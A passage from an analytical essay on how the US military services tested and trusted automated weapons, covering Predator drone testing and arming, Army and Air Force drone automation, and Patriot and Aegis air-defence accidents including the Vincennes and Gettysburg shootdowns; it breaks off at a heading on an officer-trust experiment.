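Other claims were less accurate. Aircraft dropped an average of 11 tons of guided bombs and 44 tons of unguided ones on each target they destroyed, although manufacturers and officials had said that one laser-guided bomb could destroy one target. The Pentagon initially reported a 98% success rate for launches of the Tomahawk land-attack missile, but a missile can launch successfully and still miss. Sensors advertised as working in all weather performed poorly in cloud, smoke, dust and humidity.

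Frederick Frostic, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, called the analysis simplistic. He argued that the more complex weapons could not be compared with older ones because they had faced the toughest defenses. *GAO Launches a Dud* had already attacked the agency's 1996 summary for giving the impression that stealth aircraft and guided weapons did no better than cheaper ones. The article appeared in Air & Space Forces Magazine, which is published by an association that supports the Air Force.

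Frostic's objection is a good reason to distrust rankings of aircraft, although F-117s were not the only aircraft to attack the heavily defended Baghdad area. But the objection does not explain why the official count of hits was higher than the records could support. GAO itself warned that the war's unusual conditions limited its lessons.

GAO found that weak damage assessment and intelligence had also made missions more expensive and less effective during the war itself. A commander who can't tell whether a bomb hit must either send another aircraft or risk leaving the target intact.

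### Counting misses and acting on them

Combat supplies conditions that peacetime testers left out, but it is a poor way to test weapons because nobody controls those conditions and the evidence is often destroyed. Even Ault's teams could not tell from combat reports whether a Sparrow had failed because of the missile or the aircraft's control system. They complained that the Navy hardly used telemetry, which transmits data from a missile in flight. To learn from combat, a service has to record every attempt, including those that produced nothing, and keep the reasons for failure separate.

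Both services had such records of the air war over Vietnam, so record-keeping alone doesn't explain why they reacted differently. Independent testers don't explain it either. The Red Baron analysts worked outside the services, but their work had less effect on training than the review by Ault, who belonged to the command that bought the Navy's missiles.

Of the five features, the role of human skill in the group's identity separates the services most clearly. The Navy had distinct fighter squadrons, including F-8 squadrons whose pilots prided themselves on dogfighting and blamed poor training for many of the misses. Air Force policy held that any graduate of pilot training could learn to fly any aircraft. Both arrangements predate the poor results of 1967 and 1968, so an analyst could have used them to make a prediction. The prediction would have been uncertain, because the Navy trained its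 Phantom crews mainly to intercept bombers, and the Air Force's instructors at Nellis also wanted realistic training.

*The Same Fight Two Ways* (Morgan, 2025) attributes the Navy's success to flexibility, unbiased reflection and rivalry between the services. The first two are close to what this checklist calls the reception of bad news. Moorer did invite criticism of the whole system, while Air Force critics had to wait for their seniors to retire. But inferring flexibility from the reforms would make the explanation circular.

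A less cultural explanation is manpower. The Air Force did not make anyone serve a second tour until everyone had served one, so it constantly needed new pilots, and it had no spare aircraft for a new program. Wartime lessons can also fade. At a Hoover Institution event in 2025, the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider said that war pushes services to change but that they tend to return to familiar practices in peacetime.

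By 1991 the Air Force had run Red Flag for 15 years, training its crews against opponents who tried hard to beat them. It still reported more F-117 hits than its records could support, and auditors who answered to Congress had to recount them. The Air Force's reports mattered for budgets because the Pentagon, in its 1993 review of its forces, cited the performance of stealth aircraft and laser-guided bombs when deciding what to buy.

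## Did the services that adopted drones ask for proof?

The US Air Force first fired missiles from its Predator drone in combat in October 2001, weeks after the Pentagon's test office had reported that even the unarmed version could not do its job. A crew flies the Predator by satellite link and decides what to attack, so it is not an autonomous weapon system. But the Air Force, a service run by pilots, had to decide how much proof it needed before using an aircraft with nobody aboard, and how much of the flying to give to a computer.

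### From demonstration to weapon

The Predator first flew in July 1994 as a demonstration project, under a Pentagon program meant to produce new technology quickly. The head of the Air Force, General Ronald Fogleman, wanted it because the service was retiring its reconnaissance jets. He set up a Predator squadron in 1995, before the Pentagon had decided which service would operate the drone. According to *Predator's Big Safari* (Whittle, 2011), the Air Force later gave development to Big Safari, an office largely exempt from the usual steps in buying a weapon, including developmental and operational tests. Big Safari aimed for an "80 percent solution" that it could deliver fast.

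During the Kosovo war of 1999, Big Safari had three weeks to add a laser to the Predator drone that could mark targets for other aircraft. It flew the modified drone over a test range a day before the deadline, but the front landing gear collapsed on landing. On the next attempt, three of four bombs hit their targets. Air Combat Command, which ran the Predator squadrons, would not take responsibility for the modified drones, and after the war it removed the lasers because they were not an official requirement. General John Jumper, who took over the command in early 2000, was furious. That June he ordered Big Safari to arm the Predator with the Hellfire, an Army anti-tank missile.

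Program officers offered Jumper a three-month plan with high technical risk and a nine-month plan with medium risk. The president of the company that made the Predator told him privately that two months and $2 million would be enough. Jumper provided $3 million and told Big Safari to carry out both plans.

The engineers worried that a launch might tear off a wing or throw the drone into a spin. In January 2001 they chained a Predator to a concrete pad and fired an inert missile, which hit a tank three miles away. They fired from the air in February, and from as high as 15,000 feet by the end of May. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Little Predator That Could* (2002) reports that 12 of 16 Hellfires scored direct hits on old tanks. Three landed just behind the target, and one missed by miles, which a defense official blamed on the missile. Excluding that shot would raise the hit rate from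 75% to 80%. With only 16 shots, the 95% confidence interval for the 75% rate runs from about 48% to 93%.

The CIA, which hoped to use the drone to kill Osama bin Laden, paid for a different trial. Big Safari built an adobe house like those at his compound in Afghanistan, put plywood figures inside and fired Hellfires at it. The missile went through the wall and into the ground before exploding, so anyone not very close to the explosion would probably have survived. The shots at tanks had verified that the missile hit what the laser marked. The house test was closer to validation because it reproduced the attack the CIA wanted to carry out, and it exposed a fault that more shots at tanks would not have revealed. The team began asking the Army's missile experts for a warhead that would scatter fragments.

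Legal reviews delayed the project more than any test result did. Air Force lawyers stopped the work for ten days until congressional leaders approved the new spending. The Pentagon also had to decide whether an armed drone counted as a ground-launched cruise missile, which a 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union had banned. Until it did, the engineers could not attach a missile to a complete Predator, so they took the wings off, rested them on sawhorses and ran wires from the launcher to the fuselage. Once they had done all they could this way, they waited nine and a half weeks for permission to continue.

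### A failed test before the war

The unarmed Predator had its operational test in Nevada in October 2000, with four aircraft and 58 people. For a week, the unit tried to keep a drone over its targets around the clock. Bad weather grounded the drone three times, and the local commander barred flights with the de-icing wings because the program office had found an unsafe flight profile.

The Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, summarized the results in its *Annual Report FY2001* (2002). The Air Force required a Predator unit to cover an area 400 nautical miles away 75% of the time. The data suggested it could manage 60%, and only by using a handover procedure that a commander banned soon after the test. Errors in locating targets were about twice the permitted size. The aircraft needed preventive maintenance every 19.4 hours on average, although it was supposed to fly for at least 20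 hours at a time. DOT&E concluded that the system was "not operationally effective or suitable".

AFOTEC, the Air Force's own test agency, had run the trial and called the Predator effective, "but not without limitations and difficulties". The two offices agreed on what had gone wrong but disagreed about how much it mattered. DOT&E compared the results with the requirements the Air Force had written. AFOTEC may have been lenient toward its own service, or it may reasonably have thought the drone was worth having despite these faults.

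The Air Force had bought all 12 systems it planned to own by the time DOT&E reported. Assessments between 1995 and 2000 had identified many of the same shortcomings, and the developers had not fixed many of them. The Air Force also described the Hellfire firings as experimental and gave DOT&E none of the results. Independent testing produced an honest report, but it didn't affect what the Air Force bought or how it used the drone.

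### What urgency did to the standard of proof

On September 4, 2001, the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, told senior officials that the armed Predator was not quite ready. Al Qaeda attacked the United States a week later, and within three days three armed Predators were in Uzbekistan. On October 7, a crew in the parking lot of CIA headquarters in Virginia used a Predator to follow the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, to a compound and fired a Hellfire missile. Whittle writes that the missile destroyed a vehicle and killed a couple of men, presumably Omar's bodyguards.

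After the attacks, commanders had much more to lose by waiting, even though the drone was no more reliable than before. In September 2000, unarmed Predators had twice filmed a man whom analysts believed to be bin Laden. The second time, no submarine was in position to fire a cruise missile. For commanders who had missed that chance, an armed drone that worked only in good weather was better than nothing. They compared the Predator with what they already had, whereas DOT&E had judged it against its requirements. One Air Force general said of the test report, "That's very interesting, because it's working well with us."

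Both could be right. DOT&E noted that units in the field used the Predator within its known limits and had found ways around many of its faults. Thomas Christie, who became DOT&E's director in July 2001, wanted testers to report what a system could already do, not only whether it had passed. That report is more useful in an emergency because a commander can use it to choose missions the system can handle.

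At least three Predators crashed in the Afghan theater in the first months of the war, two of them because ice formed on their wings. DOT&E had doubted that the Predator could fly safely with its de-icing wings, and the test had shown how much weather limited the drone without them. By March 2002, the Pentagon had lost about 20 Predators since the program began, each costing roughly $2.5 million. An Air Force official said that most went down over enemy territory, but the enemy did not necessarily shoot them down.

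Those crashes could have killed 20 pilots if the aircraft had carried any. In 2000 Thomas Ehrhard, an Air Force colonel and an expert on drones, had predicted that drones would not take on attack missions until they were as reliable as piloted aircraft. They took on those missions much sooner, probably because the people who decided to use them did not have to risk pilots' lives. This supports the expectation that a group will demand less testing when failures do not harm its own members.

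The wartime exception also outlasted the emergency. According to DOT&E's 2003 entry, *RQ/MQ-1 and MQ-9 Predator Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) System*, the operational test had covered only the unarmed version, but the Air Force now had money to build the strike version in quantity. The problem extended beyond drones. Of the 14 systems DOT&E reported on for fiscal 2004, it found two ineffective and seven unsuitable, and it warned that more unsuitable systems were reaching the troops.

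But the Air Force planned to be more careful with the Predator's larger successor, the MQ-9 Reaper. In 2002 it considered sending Reapers to units in stages while engineers were still developing them. A year later it planned several years of development, with an operational test in 2007 and a decision on full production in 2008. The Air Force was skipping tests of one drone while scheduling them for another, so a fixed attitude toward testing cannot explain both decisions.

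### Norms, rivals and beliefs

Caitlin Lee, a political scientist at RAND, attributes the Air Force's "uneven and halting" approach to the Predator to competing norms within the service. In Whittle's history, for example, one Air Force command removed lasers that its next commander wanted back. Limited career prospects were also an obstacle. Lee notes that until 2016 drone pilots had only one base where they could hope to command a wing, a major step toward becoming a general. She also argues that scholars can treat culture as a central cause and still test it against evidence, as Johnston had urged in his dispute with Gray.

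*Reluctant innovators* (2020) argues instead that the pilots who ran the Air Force and naval aviation gave drones priority only when competition from the CIA, the Army and the Navy's surface fleet forced them to. Politicians, it argues, lacked the expertise to compel the pilots themselves.

The order of events supports only part of this. The CIA at first resisted flying even unarmed Predators over Afghanistan, partly because it did not want to pay. George Tenet, then its director, later testified that his officers had hoped to take advantage of an arming program the Air Force had already begun. Whittle gives the Air Force, and Jumper in particular, all the credit for starting that program, though Whittle's publisher belongs to an association that promotes the service. CIA officials did press for faster work in 2001. They were most useful to testing as customers who needed to know what the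 missile would do to a person in a house.

*Military Innovation in the Third Age of U.S. Unmanned Aviation, 1991–2015* (Grant, 2020) compares ten Air Force and Navy programs, ranging from the Navy's simple Pioneer to jet-powered drones meant for aircraft carriers. Grant, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, doubts that any single cause explains why the services adopted drones. They tended to adopt a drone when it solved a military problem that existing forces could not and when funding was steady. Beliefs and identity strengthened or weakened that tendency. Grant also concludes that civilian leaders no longer have inordinate influence over the services, yet his introduction describes how frustrated civilians fired the Air Force's leaders in 2008 and how the service then expanded its drone fleet. Because his comparison covers adoption, it cannot show whether the drones that the services wanted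 most received the easiest tests.

Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald give beliefs a larger role in *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025), which traces American uncrewed weapons back to mines and torpedoes. They argue that two beliefs determined which systems the United States bought. One was that new technology was revolutionizing warfare, a belief that Andrew Marshall promoted for decades as head of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. The other was that machines should take risks in place of troops, which gained force after the casualties of Vietnam. Advocates used wars and other shocks to win money for their preferred systems, but each service accepted or resisted those systems depending on how they fit its identity. The Air Force, for example, took on drone missions after 2001 partly because it was insecure about its place as an independent service.

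The book is about purchases, but both beliefs could also weaken demand for tests. Someone who thinks a technology is inevitable has little reason to ask whether it works better than the alternative. The book quotes a Marine who told a roomful of colleagues that it didn't matter which they thought was better, because "Unmanned is the future". Someone who mainly wants to keep troops out of danger may accept a mediocre drone.

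Reviewers have questioned the causal account in *The Hand Behind Unmanned*. Wes Hutto, in Strategic Studies Quarterly, calls the causal process "somewhat ambiguous". The book credits individual champions, but in much of its story wars determine which champions succeed. An analyst trying to predict the next purchase would not know whether to study the advocates or the wars. Rhodes, in another review, thinks the book should have said more about operational demand. The Predator was not the most advanced drone available, but it could watch one place for longer than piloted aircraft could. This explanation is close to Grant's finding, and it accounts for the rush of 2001 without reference to culture.

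### Predator and Gray Eagle

The Army's MQ-1C Gray Eagle and the Air Force's MQ-1 Predator look almost the same and use the same underlying technology, so they make a good comparison. *How to Lose the Robotics Revolution* (Scharre, 2014) describes how differently the two services used them. Scharre had worked on policy for uncrewed systems in the Pentagon until 2013.

| | Air Force Predator | Army Gray Eagle |
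|---|---|---|
| Operators | Officers who are pilots | Enlisted soldiers |
| Controls | A joystick in a mock cockpit | A console for telling the aircraft where to go |
| Takeoff and landing | By hand | Automated |
| Location of most crews | United States | War zone |
| Aircraft per operator | Normally one | Two, with a control station due in 2015 |

Scharre attributes these differences mainly to identity. Air Force leaders see flying as what defines a pilot, so they resisted automation that took control away from pilots. The Army does not define itself by flying and readily let computers fly its drones. But soldiers expect to deploy to war, so the Army would not let crews fly missions from home between deployments, even though an internal study in 2011 had found that letting them do so would provide more surveillance at little cost. The Army also feared that if it copied the Air Force's methods,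 it would lose its drones to the Air Force.

The Air Force had some evidence against letting one person fly several drones. In early trials, operators struggled with poor displays and too many tasks. But it did not pay for better displays and try again, even after Defense Secretary Robert Gates directed nearly $50 million to the work in 2010. Officials told Scharre informally that multi-drone control was an investment for the "decade after next". Yet the Air Force had sent the Predator to war after an operational test that produced 16 reports of mission-critical deficiencies. It treated those deficiencies as problems to work around, but saw the faults of multi-drone control as a reason to wait. Urgency explains some of this double standard, but the Air Force was also short of surveillance flights in 2010, and multi-drone control could have provided more of them.

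It is harder to establish whether automation was safer. The Gray Eagle's manufacturer told Unmanned Systems Technology (2013) that the last 10,000 automated takeoffs and landings had caused no significant damage. If their outcomes were independent, the rate of significant damage would be below about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. But the manufacturer may have started counting just after a bad landing, which would make the record look better than it was.

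The Gray Eagle's reported accident rate for all phases of flight is higher than the Air Force's rate for its remotely piloted aircraft, but the two are not comparable. C4ISRNET's *These two drones are leaders in accident rates* (2018) counts 15 Gray Eagle accidents in 2016, or about 20 per 100,000 flight hours (one every 5,108). The U.S. Air Force's *Safety at center of growing RPA requirement* gives 3.83 per 100,000 hours for all of the service's remotely piloted aircraft in fiscal 2011. The Air Force counted only Class A accidents, the most serious kind, and had recently raised the damage threshold for that class from $1 million to $2 million. C4ISRNET lists 47 Gray Eagle accidents from 2013 to 2017 but only 35 Class A accidents altogether, so its yearly totals evidently include less serious ones.

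Of the Gray Eagle's 35 Class A accidents, at least 11 appear to have involved the engine and seven a lost control link. Three aircraft flew into mountains, and two ran out of fuel while circling. Automated landing would have prevented none of these, but it could prevent mistakes that pilots make near the runway. The Air Force credited better pilot training and design changes for the Predator's falling accident rate. If training made flights safer, the pilots' handling must have contributed to some of the earlier accidents. The Air Force therefore probably left landing to pilots when a machine could have done it more safely, even though its drones may have been no more dangerous overall.

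Culture is only one possible reason. The Predator was designed in a hurry in 1994, and automated landing was easier to provide by the time the Army deployed the Gray Eagle in 2009. But the Air Force also kept stick-and-rudder control for the newer Reaper. Pride could explain that choice, but so could thrift, because the early Reaper saved money by sharing the Predator's ground station. The Air Force said the Reaper's cumulative accident rate was lower than that of the piloted F-16, and attributed this to backup systems like those in piloted aircraft. Drones could evidently become much safer while still being flown by hand.

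The Air Force's Global Hawk is harder to reconcile with a general resistance to automation. The service was developing this large reconnaissance drone to fly itself while pilots still landed the Predator by hand. When its control station lost power twice during a deployment to Australia in 2001, the aircraft correctly flew its programmed route until a backup generator came on. The fighter pilots who dominated the service may have tolerated this automation because the Global Hawk carried no weapons and did not replace them. If so, a group's pride in a skill leads it to restrict machines that threaten its own work, but is a poor predictor of how it will treat other machines.

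## Why did the US Army and Navy run similar air defenses differently?

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis, both in service since the 1980s, can each detect an aircraft or missile, classify it and shoot it down without a human command. Patriot is a land battery with its own radar, control station and launchers, while Aegis is the combat system aboard American cruisers and destroyers. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argue in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that the Army came to rely on the machine's decisions and the Navy on its sailors'. The two systems are much more alike than a carrier and a torpedo, so technology should explain less of the difference in how the services run them.

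### From radar track to launch

When either system's radar picks up an object, the computer opens a track, a running record of where the object is and how it is moving. Equipment called identification friend or foe (IFF) then sends a coded radio signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder returns a coded reply. A friendly aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't reply, so an operator or the computer also considers the object's speed, course, location and electronic emissions before labeling it friendly, unknown or hostile. If the rules of engagement permit an attack, the operator or the computer launches a missile, and the radar helps guide it to the target.

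Kahn and colleagues set out which of these steps each system can automate.

| Step | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the track | By hand, or by rules that send IFF signals in a chosen area, label tracks and remove clutter | By hand, or in an automatic identification mode |
| Select threats | The system alerts sailors to threats, and they decide whether to fire | The system ranks threats, and operators decide whether to fire |
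| Fire | The system fires at anything that meets preset conditions unless a sailor stops it | The system fires at anything that meets preset conditions unless an operator stops it |

A system working as in the last row is an autonomous weapon system under the Pentagon's definition, even with a person watching. But the Aegis and Patriot designs differ. Sailors can switch on the Aegis identification rules one at a time. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, calls its automatic mode mostly "all-or-none" in *Patriot Wars* (2017), with few points where operators can influence the computer's actions.

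### How automatic fire became the Army's default

Patriot's engineers adapted the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, commanders would have accepted a high risk of hitting the wrong thing. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly and objects are easier to confuse. Studies that Hawley worked on before 1984 suggested that the logic handled unusual or ambiguous situations too unreliably to use against aircraft. When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

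The Army changed its mind after the 1991 Gulf War. A ballistic missile arrives too fast for an operator to manage each step, so crews facing Iraqi Scuds switched Patriot to automatic. The Army announced that Patriot had intercepted 45 of 47 Scuds. According to Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003), the Army later reduced its claim to 79% of the Scuds over Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel, while GAO put the overall figure at 9% and the Israeli military at 2%. Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues were still reviewing the argument over these numbers in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (1999).

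The first, flattering figure had the most influence on what the Army did next. Hawley recalls that the Army came home "very full of itself", despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. It then reduced its crews' training and experience. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against relying on the automatic mode, but he failed to persuade the people who developed Patriot and its training. By 2002 Army guidance made automatic engagement the default.

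Hawley has a personal interest in showing that he was right. But he wrote his warning 11 years before the accidents, and an Army investigator later told him he had predicted everything.

A permanent Army culture cannot easily explain the reversal, because the Army went from forbidding automatic fire to making it the default in 18 years. The new job of stopping ballistic missiles explains part of the change, but not why the Army trained its crews less as it asked them to supervise more automation.

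### The shootdowns of 2003

On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy's and hit it with a missile, injuring no one. About a week after that, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

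The Navy pilot died despite a constraint that commanders had added after the Tornado shootdown. They had ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before any launch, but the computers stayed in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. When radar interference produced a false missile track, the officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that this officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that a ready launcher would fire at once. One launcher fired an interceptor toward the false track, and the interceptor's seeker switched on and found the F/A-18.

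The standby rule depended on a tired or frightened person remembering which mode the machine was in. A confirmation step in the software would have been more reliable, because the launcher could not have fired until someone responded.

The next constraint came from the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units. It barred them from firing, even in self-defense, unless an Air Force controller approved the shot. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. Air Force pilots had good reason to want this rule, since the batteries' radars kept locking on to their aircraft. But it put Patriot crews at greater risk from incoming missiles because, as Hawley points out, a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask permission. The rule did no harm in 2003 only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at areas that Patriot was defending.

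### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Its crews engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending and probably stopped every one. But the Army had trained them to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks, then deployed them in a war where coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile.

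Because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles, even a tiny error rate was serious. If Patriot had mistaken one friendly flight in 4,500 for a missile, it would have produced about nine false targets, as many as there were real ones. It actually fired on two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500. An operator who trusted the system because it was nearly always right about aircraft would still have been wrong about two of the 11 targets it engaged, or 18%.

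No practical trial could have measured an error rate that low. Showing with 95% confidence that it was below 1 in 20,500 would have taken about 61,000 friendly flights without a mistake, about one and a half times as many as the coalition flew in the whole campaign. But testers could find the fault without measuring the rate, and *Machine Failing* notes that operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. The Army neither corrected the fault nor taught operators about it. Training exercises had also shown that IFF worked badly, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had ever found the resolve to fix it.

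The Army therefore had the test results it needed and did not act on them. After 2003, it added checks before a launch, put similar incidents into its training, and taught operators how to question the system's classifications. But it did not substantially lengthen the training, and it kept moving soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient. Hawley reports that the same kinds of mistakes still occurred in later operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

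He also thinks the official requirement for "positive human control" had little effect, because officials considered it met if a "warm body" was at the controls. The general who asked for his help after the shootdowns described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

### Several sailors for one track

In the Navy, several qualified officers and enlisted sailors are responsible for identifying a radar track, and they can do it by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. In a 1991 training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues, the Navy warned that IFF might be malfunctioning and told sailors to send aircraft to look at a contact that did not reply. It also described training in combat systems as "a never-ending process". Christi Montgomery, a Navy commander, writes in *Trust in the Machine* (2019) that ships on peacetime missions normally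 require an operator's permission before Aegis fires, although its designers built it to operate autonomously.

The manual is limited evidence of restraint. It told sailors to "assume that the contact is an enemy" if time was short and the correct reply did not come. Distrust of the equipment could therefore make a crew quicker to shoot. The manual also appeared three years after the Navy's worst Aegis accident, so it may reflect lessons from that accident rather than the Navy's earlier culture. The Army's 2002 guidance, by contrast, came before the shootdowns it helps to explain.

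Montgomery argues that restraint has become dangerous. In her fictional scenario, supersonic missiles hit a destroyer in the South China Sea less than five seconds after the crew sounds the alarm. A navy that always requires human approval before firing has to accept that some ships may fire too late.

### Correct data aboard the *Vincennes*

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when its radar detected an aircraft taking off from Iran. The crew identified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending toward the ship, although the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed it climbing. About four minutes after the aircraft appeared, the captain fired two missiles at it. The aircraft was an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, and all 290 people aboard died.

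Navy and congressional investigators blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment", the tendency to see what one expects. The crew had reason to expect an attack, since an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate *Stark* the year before and intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend. Later researchers put more blame on the amount of information and the way Aegis displayed it. *Machine Failing* describes two possible mistakes.

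- The screens gave altitude as a number but did not show whether it was rising or falling. Sailors had to compare readings in their heads or on paper, and someone may have misread a shrinking distance as a shrinking altitude.
- The frigate *Sides* was tracking the airliner too, under a different number. Aegis may have merged the two tracks, kept the number used by *Sides*, and given the old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier far away. Anyone who asked about the old number would have heard, correctly, that the aircraft was descending.

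The case doesn't quite fit Kahn and colleagues' description of it as an example of bias against automation, because either mistake could happen without anyone seeing the machine's output and rejecting it. If the second explanation is right, the crew trusted Aegis completely but relied on its data for the wrong aircraft.

People made every important decision aboard the *Vincennes*, so human approval alone was not a sufficient constraint. The crew missed the correct answer their system gave them, whereas in the Patriot case people accepted a wrong one. Approval can catch an error only if the person has time and an independent way to check. The *Vincennes* crew also had much more to fear from holding fire than from shooting, because a mistaken shot would kill strangers rather than them.

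The Navy had not tested Aegis especially hard either. Three weeks after the shootdown, GAO published a review of weapons trials, based on interviews completed before the incident. Some trials had taken place at the contractor's site in New Jersey, where the system could not fire missiles. In trials at sea, threats came only from a predictable area, and crews could tell that an attack was coming when aircraft left that area. Newsweek later reported that the Navy feared Congress would stop funding Aegis if it failed. The Navy kept more people in control of its weapon than the Army did but had not demanded more proof that the weapon worked, which suggests that testing and constraint need separate explanations.

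### The *Gettysburg* in 2024

Early on December 22, 2024, the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. A second missile from the cruiser passed one or two plane lengths behind another F/A-18. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and missiles at the ships that night, and *Gettysburg* had labeled the downed jet as a missile.

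The Navy's investigation found errors much like the Army's in 2003. IFF and the data link between ships and aircraft had been failing for weeks. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that both were working. Someone on a voice circuit said "Stop shooting at us", but the officer in charge of the watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. In the 45 days before the incident, *Gettysburg* had spent only seven with the ships it was supposed to protect. According to Task & Purpose, the investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent".

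The contrast that Kahn and colleagues draw between the services does not fit *Gettysburg* that night, even though the Navy had taught sailors in 1991 to distrust this same equipment. That habit may have eroded, as written procedures often do in practice, or it may always have been stronger in the manual than aboard ship. Fatigue and rushed wartime training are also possible causes.

The Navy responded faster than the Army had, but only after losing an aircraft. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* cites an officer who said the IFF fault affected ships across the fleet. By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk, and that an accurate assessment would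 have inspired "a questioning attitude".

### Faults that were there before the crew

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* that explanations based on crews and their culture start too late in a system's life. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that engineers make 70 to 90% of the decisions relevant to safety while a system is still a concept. The Pentagon has usually bought software by a "waterfall" method, in which a contractor fixes the requirements, then designs, builds and tests the system, and its users have little say until the end. Ding thinks this method causes accidents in three ways.

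- **Confusing controls.** Nobody learns early enough that users will misread a display or press the wrong button. Hawley told Ding that an insect landing on an early Patriot console could change its settings. The Army fielded the console anyway, because it had already spent the money.
- **Hidden weaknesses.** Developers do not know how crews will really use the system, so they fail to plan for it.
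- **Known faults that stay.** Testers or users find a danger, but by then a redesign would cost too much or take too long.

Ding's example of a hidden weakness is a Patriot failure in the last days of the Gulf War. On February 25, 1991, a Scud hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery there never fired at it. Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second, but a binary computer cannot store one-tenth exactly, so its clock drifted. After 100 hours of continuous running, the clock was off by about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than 500 meters in that time, so the radar searched for it in the wrong place. Specialists knew of the problem and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

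A clear order to restart the computer every few hours would have prevented this, so Ding goes too far in concluding that no improvement in the Army's culture could have. He is right that the developers misunderstood how soldiers used their system, but the Army could have told them.

The *Vincennes* case offers better support. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that developed Aegis, had served in Vietnam on ships with earlier systems. In the mid-1970s he asked for an indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and ended up "screaming" at his boss about it. His managers objected that the screen was already crowded, that the radar might not measure the change accurately, and that the Navy had never asked for the indicator. Jaffe recalls that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in one meeting of a few hours and sent officers who had never operated such systems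 in combat. The official report on the shootdown refers to the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA.

The third accident Ding discusses is the collision of the destroyer *John S. McCain* with an oil tanker near Singapore on August 21, 2017, which killed ten sailors. The ship had touch-screen steering that let crew members at different stations take control of different propellers, and they lost track of who was steering. The Navy had not consulted its own experts on how people use machines. In a Navy survey afterward, crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. The crew was also exhausted and poorly trained, so design was only part of the cause.

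For contrast, Ding describes the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. The Air Force scheduled flights with software from Kessel Run, its in-house unit that develops software in short cycles with constant advice from users. When the number of flights overloaded the program, the team repaired it within 12 hours, and the airlift evacuated more than 120,000 people. This is a single success, and scheduling software has little in common with a missile system. Ding notes that the worst likely result was an aircraft landing somewhere that would not accept its passengers.

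### Does procurement replace culture as the explanation?

Contractors developed both Patriot and Aegis by the waterfall method, so procurement can help explain why both had dangerous faults, but not why the Army made automatic fire the default while the Navy kept sailors in the decision. It also doesn't explain why the Army reversed its instructions to crews after 1991, since the development method stayed the same. The design of the two systems may have contributed, because Patriot's fire was harder to automate in small steps than Aegis's. But Patriot had the same all-or-none mode in 1984, when the Army told crews not to use it.

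Some of what Ding calls procurement is also culture in another part of the organization. He writes that senior buying officials "grew up with" the waterfall method and may see little reason to change it. Whether a young engineer with combat experience can overrule his managers, or a sailor can reject a steering console, depends on who may question whom. Researchers who study crews tend to overlook the officials and engineers because they work in program offices and factories. An analyst applying the five features should score the office that buys a weapon separately from the unit that fires it.

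But culture is not the whole explanation. A Pentagon software standard limited how much Aegis's designers could work with its users and revise the requirements, whatever either group wanted. Established contractors also profit from the waterfall method and have lobbied to keep it. Ding's explanation would be strongly supported if the accident rate fell after the Pentagon changed its rules and contracts, while crews trained and fought as before.

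The Navy may provide such a test, because it is moving Aegis toward continuous updates. Frequent updates let users correct a bad display sooner but leave operational testers less time to judge each version. The Navy received its first destroyer with the newest version of Aegis in June 2023 and expects to finish that version's operational tests in fiscal 2028. In *Aegis Modernization Program*, an entry in its fiscal 2025 report, the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) judged an update to the older version "not currently operationally suitable" because of its low reliability. The office did not yet have enough data to say whether the newest version was effective.

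## Do officers trust an AI more when it has been tested?

The Patriot crews who left their computers on automatic in 2003 were following Army guidance, so their behavior is weak evidence of how much individual soldiers trusted the machine. An experiment can isolate individual trust by changing what people hear about a machine and keeping everything else the same. The most direct experiment took place at the US Military Academy at West Point, whose cadets become Army officers.

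### Friend or enemy?

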